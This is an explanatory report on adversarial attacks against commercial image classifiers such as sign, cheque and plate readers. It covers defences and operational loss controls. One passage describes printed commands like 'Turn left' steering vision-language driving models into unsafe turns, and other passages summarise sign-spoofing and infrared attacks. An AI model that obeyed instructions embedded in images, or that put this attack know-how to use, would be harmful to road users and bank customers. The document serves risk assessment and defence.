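Researchers presented the first large-scale test of published academic attacks on commercial sign readers at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system but did not carry over well to others, so the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is spatial memorization, a common design in which the system remembers a sign after recognising it, even if the camera then loses sight of it.

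Suppose a car takes 20 pictures on its way to a stop sign, and an attack has an 84.8% chance of spoiling each one, independently of the others. The chance that it spoils all 20 is 0.848²⁰, or about 4%. In the other 96% of approaches, the car reads the sign correctly at least once and remembers it. Consecutive pictures are similar, so the real chance of spoiling all 20 would be higher than 4%, but it could still be far below 84.8%.

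Memory instead helps the attacker when the sign is invented, because one recognition may be enough. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes images designed to look like a sign to a car but like a logo or street art to a person. At night, a research detector recognised the fake stop sign in 47.8% of cases. At that rate, at least one recognition in 20 independent pictures would be almost certain.

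The same researchers drove two cars from unnamed leading brands past images that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign or a "Children Crossing" sign. Each car passed each arrangement ten times while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each drive, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one success could not count again in the next drive. The cars showed the nonexistent sign in 97% of drives.

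A car that shows a fake stop sign on its dashboard may not brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where the car stopped for their fake sign in all ten runs but never for any of three earlier versions of the attack. One of these had fooled the detector it was designed for in 98.6% of digital tests, but on a real road it worked only from about 15 metres, compared with 30 metres for the new one. The researchers think this shorter range left the simulated car too little time to react. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried printed patterns meant to make a car's software detect a stop sign. Several patterns fooled the recognition model without making the vehicle stop, and the researchers could not yet explain why.

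Much new work still tests only the classifier. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, mainly on a research network. Such a study can reveal a new weakness, but its success rate should not be used to estimate how many cars would misread a sign.

### Attacks that bypass a classifier test

Many car cameras record near-infrared light, which people can't see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) used it to project patterns onto signs, with equipment that cost less than $50. In physical tests the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time, including from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attack works only if the camera has no infrared filter, and testing the classifier on ordinary image files would not reveal whether it has one.

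*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed a rotating infrared display in front of real signs and photographed them from 5 to 20 metres. With the lights off, both research networks read a 30 km/h sign correctly at every distance. With the lights on, the networks gave it labels such as "no vehicles" or "keep right". The lights-off test was needed to rule out misreadings caused by the display covering part of the sign.

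An attack can succeed even when the software reads every word correctly, so a test that counts only misreadings would miss it. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes tests of driving systems built on models that process both pictures and text. Printed commands such as "Turn left" changed the decisions of one system, DriveLM, in 81.8% of attempts. In one example, it chose to turn even though pedestrians were crossing the road.

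### Writing a test plan

Before the test, the operator should write down what the attacker wants and can do. Otherwise a tester can choose an unrealistic attack that always works, or a weak one that never does. A plan might look like this for two systems:

| Part of the plan | Cheque deposit by phone | Sign reader in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Receive more than the cheque is worth | Make the car obey a false sign or miss a real one |
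| Outside attacker's access | A customer account | The roadside |
| Better-informed attacker's access | A private copy of the software, with confidence scores | The network's internal settings |
| Limits | Ten attempts a day, and no change that a bank clerk would notice | Nothing that drivers would find suspicious |
| Start and end of the test | From the phone's camera to the withdrawal | From the car's camera to the brakes |
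| Loss to record | Money withdrawn before correction | Unnecessary stops, missed stops and changes in speed |

Testing with an outsider's access shows what a customer or passer-by could do now, while testing with knowledge of the software shows what could happen after a leak, or if the vendor licenses the same software to the wrong person. If only the better-informed attack works, the operator's safety depends on keeping the software private.

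The plan also needs a way to check whether an image would look suspicious. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people about their image. Only 21% thought it contained a real stop sign, so most people did not make the detector's mistake. But only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, which suggests that a driver or highway inspector might well notice it.

The tester should also process unaltered items in the same way, because some errors would have happened without an attack. If the software misreads 2 of 100 ordinary cheques and 5 of 100 altered ones, the alteration probably explains only about three of the five errors, and even those could be due to chance. A small test can also miss a serious weakness. If all ten attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the formula used for random audits.

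Two attacks can rank differently by financial loss than by success rate. Suppose one attack changes the label on 40 of 100 cheques, but the bank holds all 40 for review and pays none of them. Another changes three labels, and the bank overpays $300 on each cheque. The first attack has the higher success rate but costs the bank $12 in reviews, while the second costs it $900. If the bank measured only success rate, it would fix the first attack before the more expensive second one.

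Testers should use dummy accounts and closed roads, so that the test doesn't itself cause a wrong payment or a collision.

### Letting the tester adapt to the defence

A fixed test runs a list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it, and must try again whenever the defence changes.

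Cheque readers convert images to pure black and white, which removes most faint grey changes. A bank that tested only those changes would have wrongly concluded that its reader was safe. Balkanski and colleagues designed their attack for black-and-white images, flipping about 12 pixels in the amount written in figures and 15 in the amount written in words.

Defences can also pass fixed tests by disrupting the calculation an attack relies on. A white-box attack usually calculates the gradient, which is how the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and uses it to choose the next change to the image. If the defence first rounds the pixel values, a tiny change often has no effect, and the calculation returns zero. The attack then stalls, although images that would mislead the network still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can look for them in another way.

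In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed 13 defences published at leading machine learning conferences. The defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence, but these were incomplete. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. An operator should therefore pay a skilled tester and give them the defence's full design, instead of relying on a standard set of attacks.

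When testers combine results from several attacks, they should count an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two attacks each fool the system on 30% of images. If they work on entirely different images, an attacker who tries both can fool it on 60%. Only 40% of images are then safe, rather than the 70% that reporting the attacks separately would suggest.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a defence for sign readers that still needs this kind of test. The researchers attached two printed bars to a real speed limit sign and photographed it at four distances. The defence raised the number of correct readings by four networks from 6 to 12 out of 16. The improvement is encouraging, but all 16 cases come from one altered sign, and the researchers had designed the bars to fool other models. They left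 testing against attackers with direct access to the defended network for future work.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network while training it. For each picture, a program searches for the small change that does most to increase the network's error. The network then trains on the altered picture with the correct label. In symbols, the developer looks for the settings θ that minimise the average of

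max L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), for changes δ with no pixel value above ε in size

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, L the measure of error and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, researchers often set ε to 4/255. There are 255 steps of brightness between black and white, so each value may change by at most four steps, which is hard to see.

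The search increases the computation needed for training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used networks trained with a three-step search for every picture. Three of the four networks went through the ImageNet training pictures 300 times. Each search step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training took about four times as much computation as it would have without the search.

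Adversarial training helps but still leaves many pictures open to attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares hardened models on AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable test. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack.

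| Pictures | Largest change per pixel value | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 26–64% | 50–84% |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes | 8/255 | 27–64% | 82–94% |

Even the best hardened model scored almost ten percentage points lower on clean ImageNet pictures than an ordinary reference model, which scored 93.6%. A substantial gap remained when *VanillaBench* compared hardened and ordinary models with the same architecture. Some hardened models matched ordinary ones, but only on CIFAR-10, in a test that limited the total change to a picture rather than the change to each pixel.

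The best published robust accuracy is somewhat higher than the table suggests. Results from the RobustBench leaderboard, reproduced in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, include a 2023 model trained with an additional 50 million synthetic images that has 71.07% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy. The two sources may have included different models. Even that model mislabels about 29 of 100 pictures under attack. The leaderboard also marks results for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, so its robust accuracy figures are best treated as upper limits that more persistent testing might lower.

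Whether a bank should accept lower accuracy on ordinary cheques to make its reader harder to attack depends on how often it is attacked. Suppose hardening makes the reader misread an additional 0.5% of ordinary cheques, and each error costs $15. Over a million cheques, the bank would lose $75,000 to 5,000 extra errors. If each successful attack costs $300, the hardening must prevent 250 of them to break even. If it halved the 17.1% success rate from the cheque study, attackers would have to prepare about 2,900 altered cheques for every million ordinary ones for the bank to recover its losses. Few banks are likely to face that many, and a review rule for large cheques would probably be cheaper.

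The training also covers only the kind of change the developer chose. Flipping a pixel from black to white changes it by 255 steps, not four, and a sticker can change a whole patch of a sign by nearly as much. A high score against faint changes is therefore weak evidence of protection against either attack. When a vendor claims robust accuracy, the operator should ask which changes the test allowed.

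### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter its label. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. The noise is much stronger than an attacker's faint, carefully placed changes, so those changes have less effect on the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change must be before it could alter the most common label.

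The size of a change here is its distance from the original image. To calculate it, square the change in every pixel value, add the squares and take the square root. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the guaranteed radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ʙ))

The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier assigns the winning label to a noisy copy with a probability of at least *p*ᴀ, and each other label with a probability of at most *p*ʙ. Φ converts a number of standard deviations from the mean into the share of a normal distribution below that point, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share back, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

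The formula comes from the worst case, in which a change of size *r* reduces the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ᴀ) − *r*/σ) and increases a rival's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*ʙ) + *r*/σ). The radius is the value of *r* at which these two probabilities are equal. Any smaller change leaves the winner ahead, however the attacker finds it.

With σ = 0.5, *p*ᴀ = 0.99 and *p*ʙ = 0.01, R is about 1.16. In a greyscale image, the guarantee therefore covers flipping one pixel from black to white, a change of size 1, but not flipping two, a change of size √2 (about 1.41). In a colour image, it doesn't cover even one flipped pixel, because the red, green and blue values all change, which makes the size √3 (about 1.73).

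An attack that flips 12 pixels on a cheque has size √12, about 3.46. To cover it at the same probabilities, σ would have to be almost 1.5, so the typical noise would be larger than the difference between black ink and white paper. Software would be very unlikely to read 99% of such copies as the same amount. The guarantee is still useful against small changes spread across a picture, but it can't replace comparing each cheque with the payer's own list.

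The operator also has to estimate *p*ᴀ from a limited number of copies. If 300 copies all receive the same label, the operator can be 95% confident that *p*ᴀ is at least 0.99. Being 99.9% confident of the same bound takes about 690 copies, again all with the same label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore describes the guarantee as probabilistic. A bank could take hundreds of readings of a large cheque, but a car may not have time to do the same for each scene, because it has to classify a new one many times a second.

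On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of pictures against changes with a Euclidean distance below 0.5. This figure isn't comparable with the 64% robust accuracy from adversarial training, which allows larger changes. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 gives a distance of about 6.1, roughly 12 times the limit of the smoothing guarantee. However, the guarantee covers every possible change within its limit, while the 64% depends on which attacks were tried.

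Certification guarantees that a label won't change within a given radius, but the label may still be wrong. If the classifier consistently labels noisy copies of an ordinary apple "organic apple", that label can be certified too, and an attacker can exploit this. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* describes altered images for which a smoothed network certifies the wrong label within some distance. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also cites the Shadow Attack on certified defences as evidence that such defences need adaptive testing.

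Researchers have tried to fit the noise more closely to the likely attack, for example by protecting some directions of change more than others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this work and notes several negative results for smoothing. An operator needs to know whether the guarantee covers the changes a real attacker would make.

### Patches and hidden scores

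Certified defences against patches assume a limit on the patch's size rather than on the strength of the change. One approach cuts the picture into vertical strips, classifies each strip separately and chooses the most common label. Suppose there are 20 strips and the patch is narrower than one strip, so it can touch at most two. If 14 strips are labelled "stop" and four have the next most common label, "stop" leads by ten. Switching two strips from "stop" to the other label reduces that lead by only four, so the patch can't change the result.

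This protection fails if the patch is larger than the designer assumed or if there are several patches. For example, a horizontal bar across the whole sign would touch every strip. Each strip contains only part of the sign, so the software may also become less accurate on ordinary pictures. A shop that expects small price stickers on fruit might accept those limits, but a carmaker can't control how much of a sign a vandal covers.

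Hiding confidence scores slows an attacker who learns from repeated queries, as in the cheque study. Zimmer and colleagues also relied on scores, which they assumed an attacker could get through something like a car's debug interface, and a carmaker can restrict that interface. Hiding scores would not have stopped Ma and colleagues, who designed their fake signs on an openly available detector and found that the same images worked on two commercial cars. The driver's display also shows what the car has recognised, so anyone with access to such a car can see which attempts worked.

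A filter on the camera could do more against infrared attacks than changes to the network. In ordinary driving, though, the filter reduces what the camera can see in low light and can make lane markings harder to detect. Zimmer and colleagues instead propose software that looks for infrared patterns on signs, which scored up to 99% on a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Before choosing this software over a filter, a carmaker should have it tested by someone who adapts the attacks to try to evade it.

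### Official requirements

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary guidance and sets no minimum score. An operator can use the taxonomy's terms in a contract to specify the tests it expects from a vendor. The taxonomy also describes adversarial training and randomised smoothing as defences that can both reduce accuracy.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to cause a mistake. The article doesn't prescribe adversarial training or any other method, and it sets no minimum accuracy under attack.

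The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as many kinds of facial recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Many of these systems may fall outside Article 15 even then. A plate reader that only sends toll bills, or a camera that only prices fruit, is probably not high-risk under the Act. Cars fall mainly under the EU's separate vehicle approval rules. If operators of these systems want an adaptive test from their vendor, they will usually have to write it into the contract, along with the attacker's level of access and the loss the test must measure.

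## Limiting the loss that any run of errors can cause

Tests and hardening can make a classifier harder to fool, but they can't guarantee that nobody will fool it. An operator can plan for the worst by assuming that an attacker fools the classifier every time. The loss then depends on rules outside the classifier, such as a daily limit on each customer's deposits.

### The worst-case loss

Suppose a bank lets customers deposit cheques by phone. An attacker controls *N* accounts, each of which can deposit up to *c* dollars a day. The bank takes *T* days to notice and freeze the accounts, and recovers a share *r* of the money. Then:

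loss ≤ *N* × *c* × *T* × (1 − *r*)

With 200 accounts, a limit of $500 and three days, the attacker can deposit $300,000. If the bank recovers 40%, it loses $180,000.

| Change | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| None | $180,000 |
| 100 accounts instead of 200 | $90,000 |
| A limit of $250 instead of $500 | $90,000 |
| 1.5 days instead of three | $90,000 |
| Unrecovered share of 30% instead of 60% | $90,000 |

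The bank can lower the limit in an afternoon, but to recover 70% of the money instead of 40%, it may need help from other banks that have already received it.

The formula leaves out the attack's success rate because the bank assumes it is 100%. A lower rate might not reduce the loss much. An attacker with a private copy of the software could test cheques on it, discard those that fail, and still use up the $500 limit every day. Better recognition would make the attacker prepare more cheques, which may discourage some attackers, but it wouldn't reduce the most they could steal.

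The formula also covers chemically altered cheques that the software reads correctly. It overstates the loss from many misreadings, because part of the deposit is genuine. For example, a $72 cheque misread as $92 counts as $92 towards the limit, but the attacker gains only $20.

The bank has to count days by when its daily limit resets. U.S. Bank has described a daily limit that resets at 10 p.m. Central Time. An attacker who starts at 9:30 p.m. can use two days' limits within an hour, and four within 72 hours. In the example, that would raise the loss to $240,000. A limit that applies to any 24-hour period would prevent most of this increase.

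### How many accounts an attacker can control

The number of accounts is the weakest assumption in the formula. The bank sets the limit and can practise freezing accounts quickly, but the attacker decides how many accounts to use. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200, the loss would be $1.8 million. Attackers can open accounts with stolen identities, take over existing ones or pay account holders to cooperate.

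Identity checks help by making each account more expensive to obtain. In the example, an account brings in $1,500 over three days, of which the attacker keeps $900. If each account costs more than $900 to open or buy, the attacker loses money no matter how many accounts they have. If it costs $100, the attacker makes $800 on each account and can profit by getting more. Identity checks can also be fooled, as in the case of the man who allegedly passed them wearing wigs.

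Many banks give new accounts lower limits. U.S. Bank has set them as low as $50 for accounts less than 90 days old, which would limit the attacker to $90 per account in the example. But an attacker can wait until the limit rises. HomeTrust Bank's *Mobile Deposits*, an undated page, gives a daily limit of $500 for a customer's first 30 days and $2,500 afterwards. If the attacker waited a month before using 200 accounts, the worst-case loss would rise from $180,000 to $900,000. Raising the limit after a customer's earlier cheques have cleared is safer than raising it based on the account's age alone.

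Applying a deposit limit to each person stops customers from raising their limit by opening more accounts. U.S. Bank's *Is there a limit on how much money I can deposit* explains that its limits apply to the customer, who can divide the amount among any number of accounts. USAA's *Deposit@Mobile FAQ* describes a similar daily limit across all the accounts a customer owns. Neither rule stops an attacker with 200 stolen identities, because each identity has its own limit.

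To limit the loss across many accounts, the bank needs a cap on their combined deposits. Suppose it allows all accounts less than a year old to deposit a combined $50,000 a day without a person checking. An attacker who uses only these accounts can make at most $150,000 in unchecked deposits over three days, and the bank loses at most $90,000 after recovery, however many accounts the attacker has. An attacker could use up the cap every morning and leave none for honest customers, so the bank should send further deposits to reviewers instead of rejecting them. It also needs a cap for older accounts, or the attacker will buy those.

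### Deposit limits and their cost to honest customers

Published limits on mobile deposits vary widely. Mountain America Credit Union's *Is there a limit on how many mobile deposits I can do* gives a typical total of $5,000 a day, with no limit on the number of cheques. Radifi Credit Union's *Are there any limits for deposits made with Mobile Check Deposit?* gives a maximum of $2,500 and says most members can deposit up to three items a day. A limit on the number of cheques slows someone testing altered images on the live system, even if the amounts are tiny.

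A limit over a longer period reduces the damage when a bank is slow to notice errors. Ally Bank allows deposits of up to $50,000 in one business day but only $250,000 in 30 days, according to its *Deposits FAQs*. An account that deposits the daily maximum reaches the 30-day limit after five business days, so it can't add to the loss for the rest of that period, even if nobody notices. But 200 accounts could still deposit $10 million in a day, so a bank with these limits depends heavily on other controls.

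Lower limits inconvenience honest customers. U.S. Bank sends customers who reach their limit to a branch, while Ally accepts larger cheques by post. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 phone deposits a month and a $500 limit blocks 2% of them. If each of those 2,000 deposits takes the customer an extra half hour, worth $10, the limit costs customers $20,000 a month. A $1,000 limit might block only 0.5% and cost them $5,000, but it would double the worst-case loss from $180,000 to $360,000. The higher limit would save customers $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, so it is worthwhile only if such an attack happens less than once a year on average.

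### Delaying withdrawals

A bank can accept a deposit immediately but make the customer wait before withdrawing the money. If the wait is two days and the bank freezes the accounts at the end of the third day, the attacker can withdraw only the first day's deposits. The most that can leave the bank falls from $300,000 to $100,000. The bank shouldn't automatically subtract the 40% it expected to recover as well, because some of that money may have still been in the accounts, where the hold already protects it.

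Regulation CC, published in the eCFR, limits how long US banks can hold deposits. Banks must make money from most ordinary cheques available by the second business day after the deposit. They can generally delay cash withdrawals and electronic payments by one more business day, except for the first few hundred dollars. The main amounts in the rule are $275, which customers must get sooner, $550 for cash withdrawals and $6,725 for large deposits. These amounts apply for five years from July 2025, according to the CFPB's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks (Regulation CC) Threshold Adjustments*.

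Banks can place a longer hold on the part of a customer's daily cheque deposits above $6,725, and can count deposits across all of the customer's accounts towards this threshold. The usual schedule for ordinary cheques doesn't apply during an account's first 30 days. Banks can also hold a cheque for longer if specific facts suggest that the other bank won't pay it. For most cheques, an exception normally allows up to five extra business days, and a bank that wants longer has to show that the delay is reasonable.

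A doubtful reading doesn't fit these exceptions well. If the software may have misread $401 as $701, the cheque is probably good and only the amount is in question. Reviewing the amount before the second business day is better than placing a long hold.

It is also unclear whether Regulation CC covers phone deposits. America's Credit Unions' *Remote Deposit Capture* explains that regulators have not settled the question, so the contract with the customer usually decides, although state law may also matter. In Bank of America's *Mobile Check Deposit Agreement*, customers agree that the regulation's availability rules don't apply to their phone deposits, but the bank generally lets them withdraw the money on the next business day, with longer delays possible for large deposits and new accounts. Banks that release money this quickly make deposits more convenient but accept a larger worst-case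 loss. Liberty Bank's *Mobile Deposit* is more cautious with new customers. The bank holds their cheques for five business days during their first 30 days, which would cover the whole three-day attack in the example.

A hold can harm a customer who needs the money for rent. If a bank delays a doubtful cheque without giving written notice at the time of deposit, and the cheque turns out to be good, Regulation CC requires the bank either to charge no overdraft fees or to tell the customer how to get them refunded. This protection may not apply to phone deposits if the customer's contract excludes them from the regulation.

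Congress is considering longer holds under H.R. 9331, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would let banks delay cheques and wire transfers they reasonably suspect are fraudulent. Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues (2026), in *Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks*, wrote that the bill left the maximum length of these holds to regulators. LegiList's *Strengthening Transaction Oversight and Preventing Payments Fraud Act of 2026* (2026) describes an initial limit of 10 days and an extended limit of 45. The two sources may describe different versions, since a House committee reported the bill with an amendment on 1 September (U.S. House of Representatives, *Strengthening Transaction Oversight and Preventing Payments Fraud Act of 2026*, 2026).

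### Releasing payments in batches

A company that pays invoices can collect the day's payments and check them together before releasing any. Software can compare the total with a normal day's and flag suppliers whose account numbers have changed. The company can then hold the doubtful payments and release the rest. The Congressional Record's *Stopping Fraudulent Payments Act* records a US House debate on a bill to authorise pausing and segmenting payments under federal finance law.

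Batches also help catch widespread faults. If 5% of 1,000 toll bills are wrong, a person who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error before any bill goes out. But if an attacker has altered only three of 1,000 invoices, a random sample of 60 has about a 17% chance of including any of them, so the company still needs a limit on each payment. Batch release may also make honest suppliers wait an extra day for their money.

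### Shutting off automatically

An automatic shut-off stops the system from acting on labels when a measure such as losses or disputes passes a set level. The measure has to change soon after the errors begin. Suppose the bank stops automatic deposits after $20,000 in confirmed losses, but customers take two days to report a wrong payment. In those two days, the attacker's 200 accounts can deposit another $200,000. If new accounts normally deposit a total of $30,000 a day, a shut-off when that total reaches $60,000 would stop the same attack on its first day.

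Disputes over tolls come late, because a driver may not receive a bill for weeks. They can still protect an individual driver like Jilian Parker if one successful complaint makes the system hold all further notices for that plate.

A shut-off should normally send transactions to reviewers and leave the rest of the service running. It should also affect as few customers as possible, for example by covering only one plate design or group of accounts. Otherwise someone could close a whole toll system by filing false disputes. A person should find the cause before turning the system back on, because an automatic restart could let the same attack begin again every morning.

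### Staged introduction, reserves and insurance

An operator can limit the damage from new software by using it on a small share of transactions first. Suppose a toll road handles 100,000 cars a day and a wrong bill costs $21, as in the earlier example. New software that got every bill wrong would cost $2.1 million a day if it handled all the cars, but only $21,000 if it handled 1% of them. The operator can increase the share after each successful audit. However, a gradual introduction does little against an attacker who waits until the new software handles every car.

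Reserves and insurance pay for losses instead of preventing them. The bank in the example could keep $180,000 available for an attack with 200 accounts and insure itself against the additional $1.62 million it would lose if the attack used 2,000 accounts. It has to check whether the policy covers payments that its own software approved, and how large the deductible is. Toll road operators also need reserves to refund drivers immediately after a mass error.

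### When nobody can refund the harm

After a death or serious injury, the recovered share *r* is effectively zero, so the operator has to limit the harm each error can do. ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, provides a method. It covers harm from a system that works as designed but can't handle a situation, such as low sun shining into a camera. Another standard covers broken parts.

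The designers first describe what the function should do and where it will operate. They then ask what harm an error could cause, how serious it could be and whether people could still prevent it. Next they look for conditions that could trigger the error. If the risk is too high, they can improve the function, restrict it or give control back to a driver. They then test the result in known and unfamiliar situations. The standard doesn't cover deliberate attacks, but designers can ask the same questions about an altered sign.

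The most direct restriction is on what a label can trigger without other evidence:

| Label | Possible action on the label alone | Action that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A higher speed limit | Keep the present speed | Speed up, if the map agrees |
| A stop sign on a motorway | Slow down gently | Stop in the lane |
| A gun on a school camera | Alert trained reviewers | Send armed police |
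| A wanted car's plate | Follow the car | Stop the driver, after comparing the plate, make and colour |
| A suspect's face | Look for other evidence | Make an arrest |

These rules favour actions that people can undo. Following a car is easier for police to reverse than pointing a gun at someone. The rules can also cause harm when the label is right. A temporary stop sign may not be on any map, so a car that detects one on an ordinary road should slow down and prepare to stop while it checks for crossing traffic.

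When a car's recognition system keeps changing its label for an object, as happened before the Tempe crash, the car should treat the object as a possible obstacle and slow down early. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), an object 3.8 seconds ahead is 76 metres away, and moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop the car in about 67 metres. If the car waited until the object was 1.2 seconds away, it would have only 24 metres to stop and would need to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared, even if the brakes took full effect immediately.

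Lower speed also reduces the harm when braking fails. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a car at 25 mph has about 69% less than the same car at 45 mph. However, driving slower lengthens the journey, and a car much slower than the surrounding traffic can become a hazard.

### Choosing a safe state

When a system can't rely on its labels, it can enter a safe state, which is a condition with an acceptably low risk. For a cheque reader, this can mean holding the payment, and for a toll camera, not sending a bill. A car has no single safe state. Stopping may be safe in a car park but dangerous on a railway crossing or in a fast lane, and pulling over requires the car to detect that the roadside is clear.

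A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how a wrong label can make a normally sensible response dangerous. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and said updated software would have kept the car stationary.

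Designers need several responses to unreliable recognition, and rules for choosing between them. A car with a dirty camera on a motorway could slow down, leave more space and take the next exit. If it could no longer steer safely, it might have to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, despite the risk of being hit from behind.

False alarms can cause crashes too. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, with 25 metres between them. The front car brakes at 7 metres per second squared for an obstacle that isn't there. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car covers 45 metres before it starts to brake, and it will hit the car in front even if it brakes equally hard. If the front car slows at only 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind has enough time to stop. An automated system can therefore reasonably brake gently on weaker evidence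 than it would need for an emergency stop.

The same applies to a shut-off for a whole fleet. If a company finds a fault in 1,000 driverless taxis, stopping them all immediately could block junctions and delay ambulances. Unless the fault makes driving too dangerous, it would be safer for them to take no new passengers, slow down and finish their trips somewhere they can park.

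## Finding errors, stopping them and repaying the people affected

Even with limits on losses, errors continue until the operator notices them. The operator can monitor several signals, but none reveals every kind of error.

### What each signal misses

| Signal | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes, counted by type | A new fault that overcharges many people | Errors that nobody notices or that favour the customer |
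| Repeated complaints about one plate or product | An error that keeps affecting the same person | A fault that affects many people once each |
| Changes in confidence scores | A dirty camera, or images the software finds unclear | Confident misreadings |
| Differences between totals | Missing payments or stock | A correct amount charged to the wrong person |
| Random audits | Silent errors | Very rare errors, and errors that the image doesn't show |

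Disputes are more useful for finding errors when the operator counts each type separately. Suppose a toll road receives 200 disputes a week, and 20 of them come from people who say the car in the picture isn't theirs. If a new plate design adds 30 disputes of this type, the total rises by 15%, which could be normal weekly variation. But mistaken-car disputes rise from 20 to 50, which would almost never happen by chance.

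Repeated complaints about one plate need a separate count, because they barely change the totals. If one bill in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are unrelated to each other, a driver who has received one wrong bill has only about a 2% chance of another among the next 20. A second confirmed error on the same plate is therefore good evidence of a fault that will recur. Staff can spot the repeat only if their screen shows earlier complaints about that plate, including those that a contractor or another agency handled.

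Confidence scores are available immediately, so operators don't have to wait for customers to complain. If software normally sends 8% of a camera's readings to reviewers because of low confidence and the share suddenly rises to 48%, the lens may be dirty. The operator has to watch each camera separately, since that rise in one camera out of 100 would raise the overall share only from 8% to 8.4%. Scores do little to reveal errors like the one in Alameda County, where the software misread a plate with high confidence.

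Reconciliation means comparing totals that ought to agree, such as a shop's sales and its stock. It can expose errors that no customer has a reason to report, like undercharging for the organic apples. But it won't reveal that a toll camera billed the wrong driver $4, because the day's revenue is still correct.

### Speed cameras that used the wrong limit

On some English motorways, electronic signs change the speed limit according to traffic, and cameras enforce the current limit. From at least 2021, some of these cameras wrongly reported drivers for speeding. The fault was in the timing between the signs and the cameras, not in image recognition. A camera could identify the right car and measure its speed correctly but still report an offence because it was using an old limit.

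If a camera is still enforcing 50 mph after the sign changes to 60, it will report a driver who passes at 58, even though the driver obeyed the sign. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* reports that when the limit dropped, a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds may have had the opposite effect, letting some drivers escape a fine.

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's main roads, found about 2,650 wrong activations on 154 cameras. An activation is a camera's report of a possible offence and doesn't always lead to a fine. According to a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Roads Infrastructure* (2025), the affected cameras made about 6 million activations, so about 0.04% were wrong, or about 17 per camera in almost five years.

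The usual signals were unlikely to reveal this quickly. A random audit of 3,000 activations would have had about a one in four chance of containing no errors. Even if it had included one, a reviewer who checked only the plate and the measured speed would have approved it. Few drivers could have proved what a sign had shown several days earlier, and some probably assumed they had misread it.

A driver's dashcam footage showed that the sign and the camera did not match, and on 25 January 2025 Avon and Somerset police told National Highways about a possible problem on the M5 motorway. Tracy Westall, who led the government's review of the case, wrote that the fault might have stayed undetected without the footage, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas*.

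The best check would have been to compare the limit on the sign at each activation with the limit the camera used. A computer could have done this for all 6 million activations and sent only the mismatches to a person. Reviewers would not have needed to look at any pictures to find the fault.

### Nine months between the warning and the pause

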